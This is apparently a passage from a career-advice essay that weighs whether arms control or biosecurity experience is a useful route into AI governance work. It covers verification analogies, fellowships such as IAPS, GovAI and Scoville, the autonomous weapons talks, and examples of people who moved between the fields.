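|---|---|---|
| Many uses, no civil-military line | Recognising weapons work from the equipment on site | Negotiating definitions that both sides can apply |
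| Chips are hard to trace and models are easy to copy | Tracking nuclear material by its physical traces | Testing declarations and anticipating how states evade controls |
| Advantage comes by degrees and changes quickly | Detailed knowledge of existing weapons limits | Setting thresholds and settling disputes over them |
| Companies lead development | Contacts in defence ministries and knowledge of military procedure | Inspecting without exposing commercial secrets |
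| Governments disagree about the danger | Drafting detailed treaty text | Building trust through small, informal steps |

The objection is serious for some arms control specialists and nearly irrelevant for others. Someone who spent ten years measuring plutonium can apply far less of that experience to AI governance than someone who spent ten years negotiating what inspectors could measure. But a skill that remains useful may also be common. Many trade lawyers, for example, can negotiate definitions.

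### A closer match in biology

Critics who say that AI is unlike nuclear weapons often point to features that it shares with biology. Many laboratories can obtain dangerous pathogens, the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate.

The match is closest for misuse. Toner proposes that governments treat the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", and use it to prepare. For biology this could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and watching for outbreaks. Toner disclaims expertise in biosecurity and offers these only as a sketch, but people in that field are familiar with these tasks. A nuclear specialist who has spent a career trying to keep states from obtaining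 a material would have to learn to plan for a dangerous ability becoming widely available.

Biology also offers models for domestic rules. Klyman and Piliero suggest that AI companies should assess risks in secure facilities before release, as scientists do when their experiments might make a pathogen more dangerous. They would also sort laboratories into tiers by risk and give different agencies the power to authorise them and to shut them down.

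Biology is a mostly discouraging example of international control. In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons on its own, and a treaty banning them followed three years later. McNamara (2024) recommends a similar approach for AI in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps pressing others to match it. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from scientists who defected. According to Belfield, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against adding verification to the treaty because it feared for its trade secrets. AI companies could object to inspections for the same reason.

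People who work on this treaty have had to find other ways to judge what states are doing. They can look at purchases of equipment and biological materials, and at whether a laboratory's work fits its stated purpose. Shaw and colleagues think AI could help analysts combine such clues, though people would still have to interpret them. The same methods would help anyone trying to understand a foreign AI programme without access to its data centres, though they would raise suspicions more often than they would provide proof.

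Biologists also have a tradition of setting limits before governments do. In 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. Shaw and colleagues' nonproliferation centre held a conference in the same town in April 2026, where more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and national laboratories discussed nuclear and biological risks. The organisers released seven principles, one of which is that developers should help anticipate risks. Several leading companies have endorsed further meetings, and the next is due in April 2027. It is not yet known whether any company will change a product as a result.

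Experience with biological arms control is more relevant to the spread of dangerous AI capabilities than nuclear experience is, but it offers no proven way to verify an agreement. Nuclear experience still looks more useful for limiting the largest training runs, because a data centre that draws gigawatts is far easier to find than a weapons laboratory.

### Bringing the wrong model

Nuclear training could also do harm if people apply it too literally. Gibbons worries that nuclear comparisons are already misdirecting American policy. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and the energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Over 60 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and national security discussed such comparisons in Washington in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists'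 *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they found the analogy informative but incomplete, and several criticised invoking the Manhattan Project when companies do most of the work on AI.

A person trained in nuclear policy might expect secrecy to protect a lead, although Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. They might look for one decisive threshold, or plan for the worst case, which Panda warns against. They might also underrate software because they are used to things they can count.

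Specialists may be less prone to this than other people. Politicians and company heads have made many of the boldest nuclear comparisons, while Ian Stewart, Afina, Lewis and Panda, who all know the nuclear field, criticise them. Specialists who publish on the subject are probably more careful than the average specialist, but knowing how the IAEA works still makes it easier to see where a copy would fail. Participants in the Washington meeting also heard that policymakers often don't understand what current models can do, while AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations. People who know both fields could correct mistakes on either side, but a nuclear specialist would first have to learn a good deal about AI.

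Arms controllers may find their preference for treaties harder to give up. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than seeking international frameworks. If that is right, an arms controller who moves into AI and starts by designing an international inspectorate could spend years on the less urgent problem.

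## Choosing between an arms control job and direct entry

For a newcomer, the choice between an arms control job and direct entry depends on the career capital each would provide. Michael Aird's *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* (2022) divides career capital into two categories: knowledge and skills, and credibility and contacts. For each, Aird asks exactly what the person needs and whether nuclear work is the best place to get it.

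A year at a nuclear think tank might teach someone very little about chips but still give them a good reference and many useful contacts in Washington.

### Aldred's case for starting in nuclear risk

Aldred's *Nuclear Risk Overview* (2022) invited applications for a summer research fellowship at the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, where Aldred coordinated the nuclear programme. Aldred thought AI governance was one of the most valuable careers available, but posts and mentors were scarce. Aldred quotes a 2021 warning from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that researchers found it very hard to enter the field unless they could quickly become one of its top 30 or so people.

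Aldred suggested that some of the people who couldn't get into AI governance should research nuclear risk instead. They would practise research, find out whether it suited them, learn something about geopolitics and how governments coordinate, and have a finished piece of work to show employers. A beginner might even learn more this way than in AI governance, where they would mostly have been mapping the field. Only about 12 full-time staff in the existential risk community worked on nuclear risk, so there were still unanswered questions that mattered to decision-makers.

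The argument about credibility is weaker because it relies on one unnamed person who knew Washington's security circles. That person told Aldred that it was "relatively easy to get to the forefront" of nuclear risk work, and that policymakers took work on nuclear weapons and AI together more seriously than the usual AI safety concerns. Aldred marks this part as less certain than the rest.

Aldred also concedes that nuclear research doesn't teach people much about AI governance in particular or introduce them to many of the people who work on it. To address this, Aldred let the nuclear fellows join a seminar on AI governance, but a person can take a seminar like that without doing the nuclear research.

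Aldred's proposal covered only one summer of research, so it is much narrower than the general advice to take an arms control job. Aldred compared it with an unrelated internship plus some evening reading about AI. Almost any supervised research on a serious risk would beat that. Aldred did not want to divert anyone who could already get a job in AI governance.

### Aird's objections

Aird had discussed these ideas with Aldred and agreed that nuclear work could be useful preparation, but worried about motivated reasoning. People who already care about nuclear risk have a reason to hope that working on it is also good training for AI. Aird worried that they might overrate the benefits, and worried more that they might never check whether another field would train people better. Aird's examples of other fields include cybersecurity, emerging technology policy, international relations and climate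 change. Aldred accepts in a footnote that nuclear risk might not be the best field for this purpose.

Cybersecurity looks like the strongest alternative to arms control, at least for knowledge and skills. People who work in it learn to think about attackers and how chips and networks leak data, which is where most of the unsolved verification problems are. They would not learn to negotiate with a hostile government. That gap matters, but an AI organisation could probably fill it by hiring one arms control veteran.

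Aird also objected that many paths into AI governance are more direct, and that some are very open to beginners. Because people often misjudge their own chances and applying is usually quick, Aird advised them to apply for nuclear and AI posts at the same time and see what happened. Aldred agreed and added this advice to the original post.

### What has changed since 2022

The shortage of posts and mentors has eased. The *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers up to 45 places on a three-month programme at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Fellows receive $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000, plus $3,000 if they work in Washington or London. Applicants need neither technical expertise nor policy experience. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* pays $21,000 for three months in Washington, has no strict degree requirement, and is open to undergraduates and to professionals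 from related fields. Both programmes give each fellow a supervisor.

A newcomer can even learn verification this way. Mauricio Baker, an IAPS mentor in 2026, wrote the 2023 study of nuclear treaties and led one of the two large reports on AI verification. Baker's IAPS biography mentions a computer science degree and contract work for OpenAI, but no arms control job.

Still, 45 places may be few compared with the number of applicants. Programmes also close, as Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* has. Anyone rejected by every programme is in much the same position as the people Aldred was writing for.

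80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* says there are now far more open technical roles than people qualified to fill them. The main requirement is a quantitative background, and employers in Washington often value even a bachelor's degree in computer science highly. The guide illustrates the need for technical skills with the American export rules of October 2022, which restricted chips above a certain performance. Within months, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip with the same design but one specification changed, so that it fell just under the limit. The shortage doesn't help a politics graduate who can write a good policy brief but can't follow a machine learning paper.

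Nuclear work has probably also lost most of its advantage in credibility. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to stop companies from using restricted chips remotely through the cloud, so AI policy is not a fringe concern in Congress. 80,000 Hours thinks one substantial, widely read analysis of a technical issue can make someone credible without a long CV. A nuclear background may still impress defence officials, but a newcomer can now be taken seriously on AI without one.

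The forefront of the nuclear field may be harder to reach than claimed. Aldred's figure of 12 people left out nearly everyone in governments, national laboratories and the larger think tanks, and even a junior post in that wider field can be very hard to get.

### The Scoville Fellowship

The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship, founded in 1987, is a well-known way into arms control work in Washington. It places recent graduates full time with nonprofit organisations for six to nine months and takes applications twice a year. The Scoville Fellowship's *Scoville Peace Fellow* (2026), an advert for the autumn 2026 intake, lists pay of $4,283 a month, or about $25,700 for six months and $38,500 for nine. The AI fellowships above pay between $6,000 and $8,000 a month before any extra for location, but they last only three months.

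Scoville fellows also get help with health insurance, travel to Washington, and two mentors. The Scoville Fellowship's *Application Information* also lists $1,200 for courses and conferences. One fellow in 2020 used the money to attend an AI summit in Amsterdam.

Applicants need a bachelor's degree by the time they start. US citizens can apply, as can people living in the United States who already have a work visa. The selectors want excellent grades and a strong interest in peace and security, and they like some activism or advocacy. They prefer people who have not yet worked much in Washington, but they say the programme is "not intended for those who want to try a semester in Washington". In the years before 2023, they accepted fewer than 3% of applicants.

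The Scoville Fellowship's *Overview* counts 26 host organisations. Hosts have included the Arms Control Association, NTI, the Federation of American Scientists and large think tanks such as the Brookings Institution. Fellows do research, write and organise events, but may not lobby Congress. They may not get the host they want, because when several fellows choose the same host, the host picks one. Hosts also generally can't take another fellow for one or two rounds after having one, which ruled out NTI for autumn 2026, according to the Scoville Fellowship's *Participating Organizations*.

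The Scoville Fellowship's permitted topics include emerging technology, which covers AI "in a security context". A fellow could therefore spend nine months on military AI, or perhaps on chip exports, if the host organization agreed. The fellowship would then itself be direct entry into AI governance. But it would be a poor fit for someone who wanted to work on consumer protection or AI in hiring.

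### Where the demand is

Long-term demand for treaty verifiers looks weak. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) examined 128 agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. Nearly 40% of all the agreements had no oversight. The IAEA and the OPCW still need inspectors, but a person who joins them now will mostly apply rules negotiated decades ago.

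Talks about autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, are more active. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the compromise allows for either binding or optional rules. Governments had already been discussing the weapons for 13 years, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

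The talks on autonomous weapons already offer arms control work on AI. They need people who can write definitions and find wording that suspicious governments will accept. If the talks stall, Wan, Tefera and colleagues would like willing states to go ahead without the rest, as a group of states did with cluster munitions in 2007. Those states set a two-year deadline and allowed votes so that no single country could block the result. 111 countries signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar process for autonomous weapons would employ diplomats and campaigners, though probably few inspectors, and it would not limit the training of frontier models.

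A proposal in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, comes closer to inspection. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They would somewhat resemble the Americans who lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, but they would work under domestic law and evaluate software. The government would probably look first for people who understand the models. The bill is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

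Current recruitment suggests that recruiters value knowledge of weapons more than arms control experience as such. GovAI names nine useful backgrounds for its fellowship, including biosecurity, cybersecurity and China studies but not arms control, though it says the list is incomplete. The inclusion of biosecurity fits Shaw and colleagues' claim that AI companies are competing for the few people who understand dangerous weapons.

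One exception, described in *Matthew Gentzel*, is Gentzel's offer to supervise research on nuclear and AI-enabled threats at MATS, a mentoring programme for people who want to work on AI safety. Suggested subjects include arms control uses of AI, and a strong background in defence analysis or international relations is an advantage.

### People who have crossed between the fields

Yvette Bourcicot moved from weapons diplomacy to AI governance. According to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, she represented the United States in weapons policy negotiations at the United Nations and co-wrote the Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons. She later worked for Facebook and Airbnb and held a senior civilian post in the Army. As a senior fellow at IAPS in 2026, she brought together senior people to develop AI verification tools and policy. Her career was so varied that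 it's hard to say how much the UN negotiations helped her move into AI governance. She also took an AI fellowship to make the move, despite having two decades of experience.

Bourcicot is the only one of the 28 fellows in her group whose biography mentions negotiating about weapons. At least ten had worked for a government or its armed forces. This suggests that general government experience is a more common way in, but it doesn't show that IAPS undervalues arms control, because there are far fewer arms controllers than civil servants and soldiers.

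Erin Dumbacher moved into technology policy from NTI, a nuclear organisation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy* (2025), she describes starting in market research and then writing a master's thesis on applying arms control models to cybersecurity. NTI hired her in 2017 to manage an index of nuclear security in 192 countries. She thinks other candidates had more nuclear experience, but her skills in running surveys and handling data suited the project. At NTI she moved on to cyber and emerging technology. She then worked at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, and at a Pentagon office for emerging technology. She has since returned to nuclear policy. Dumbacher warns that changing fields can mean starting again several levels lower, as she did after graduate school.

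Matthew Gentzel moved from AI policy to nuclear policy. Gentzel worked on policy research with OpenAI and for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and now makes grants on nuclear weapons policy at Longview Philanthropy. Many of those grants concern how AI might affect nuclear stability, so Gentzel still uses the earlier experience.

These careers show that people can move between arms control and AI in either direction, but they are very little help in estimating the odds, because organisations tend to publish profiles of people who did well. We can't tell from them how many junior arms controllers tried to move into AI and failed, or whether Dumbacher would have reached the Pentagon sooner by another route.

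### Three people with a decision to make

Suppose a politics graduate has applied to several AI fellowships and received no offers. Aldred's advice was meant for someone in this position, and it still works fairly well. If offered a Scoville Fellowship, the graduate should probably accept, pick a host that works on AI, and spend the $1,200 on technical training. But the acceptance rate has been below 3%, so it would be unwise to count on getting in. The graduate should also look for jobs in cybersecurity policy or a legislator's office, and reapply to the AI programmes at each round.

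A longer arms control post is riskier. If the graduate starts a three-year job on nuclear policy in mid-2027, it will end in 2030, more than a year after the Geneva talks are due to produce their rules. A post that involves those talks would be much better preparation than one that deals only with missiles. If a purely nuclear job is the only offer, it is still better than unrelated work, provided the graduate keeps studying AI and publishes something on it.

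A computer scientist with an offer from an AI policy organisation should take it. Aldred never meant the nuclear route for someone in this position, and 80,000 Hours says employers can't find people with these skills. The computer scientist can learn the history of verification from books and from a mentor like Baker, and meet veterans at events like the research sprint in Uppsala. They will lack the experience of being lied to by a government official, so they should want a colleague who has it. A short fellowship is also less risky for them than for the politics graduate, since they can go back to industry if it doesn't lead to more policy work.

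An inspector with ten years in the field already has the experience, so the only question is what they would give up by moving. The senior stipend at IAPS is equivalent to $96,000 a year, within the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for inspectors' pay, but it stops after three months unless IAPS grants an extension. In return, the inspector would get an introduction to AI policy and to the people who hire for it, two things that Aldred admitted nuclear work does not provide. IAPS has a track for people who want to apply their existing professional skills to AI policy, and it allows some fellows to work remotely.

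The inspector's speciality and present employer matter too. Someone who knows how weapons programmes hide their work could be useful to an AI company's testing team straight away. An OPCW inspector nearing the seven-year limit has to find another job anyway, so loses little by trying AI. Someone with a secure post at the IAEA would give up much more by leaving, and could ask IAPS for one of its few part-time places before deciding whether to resign.
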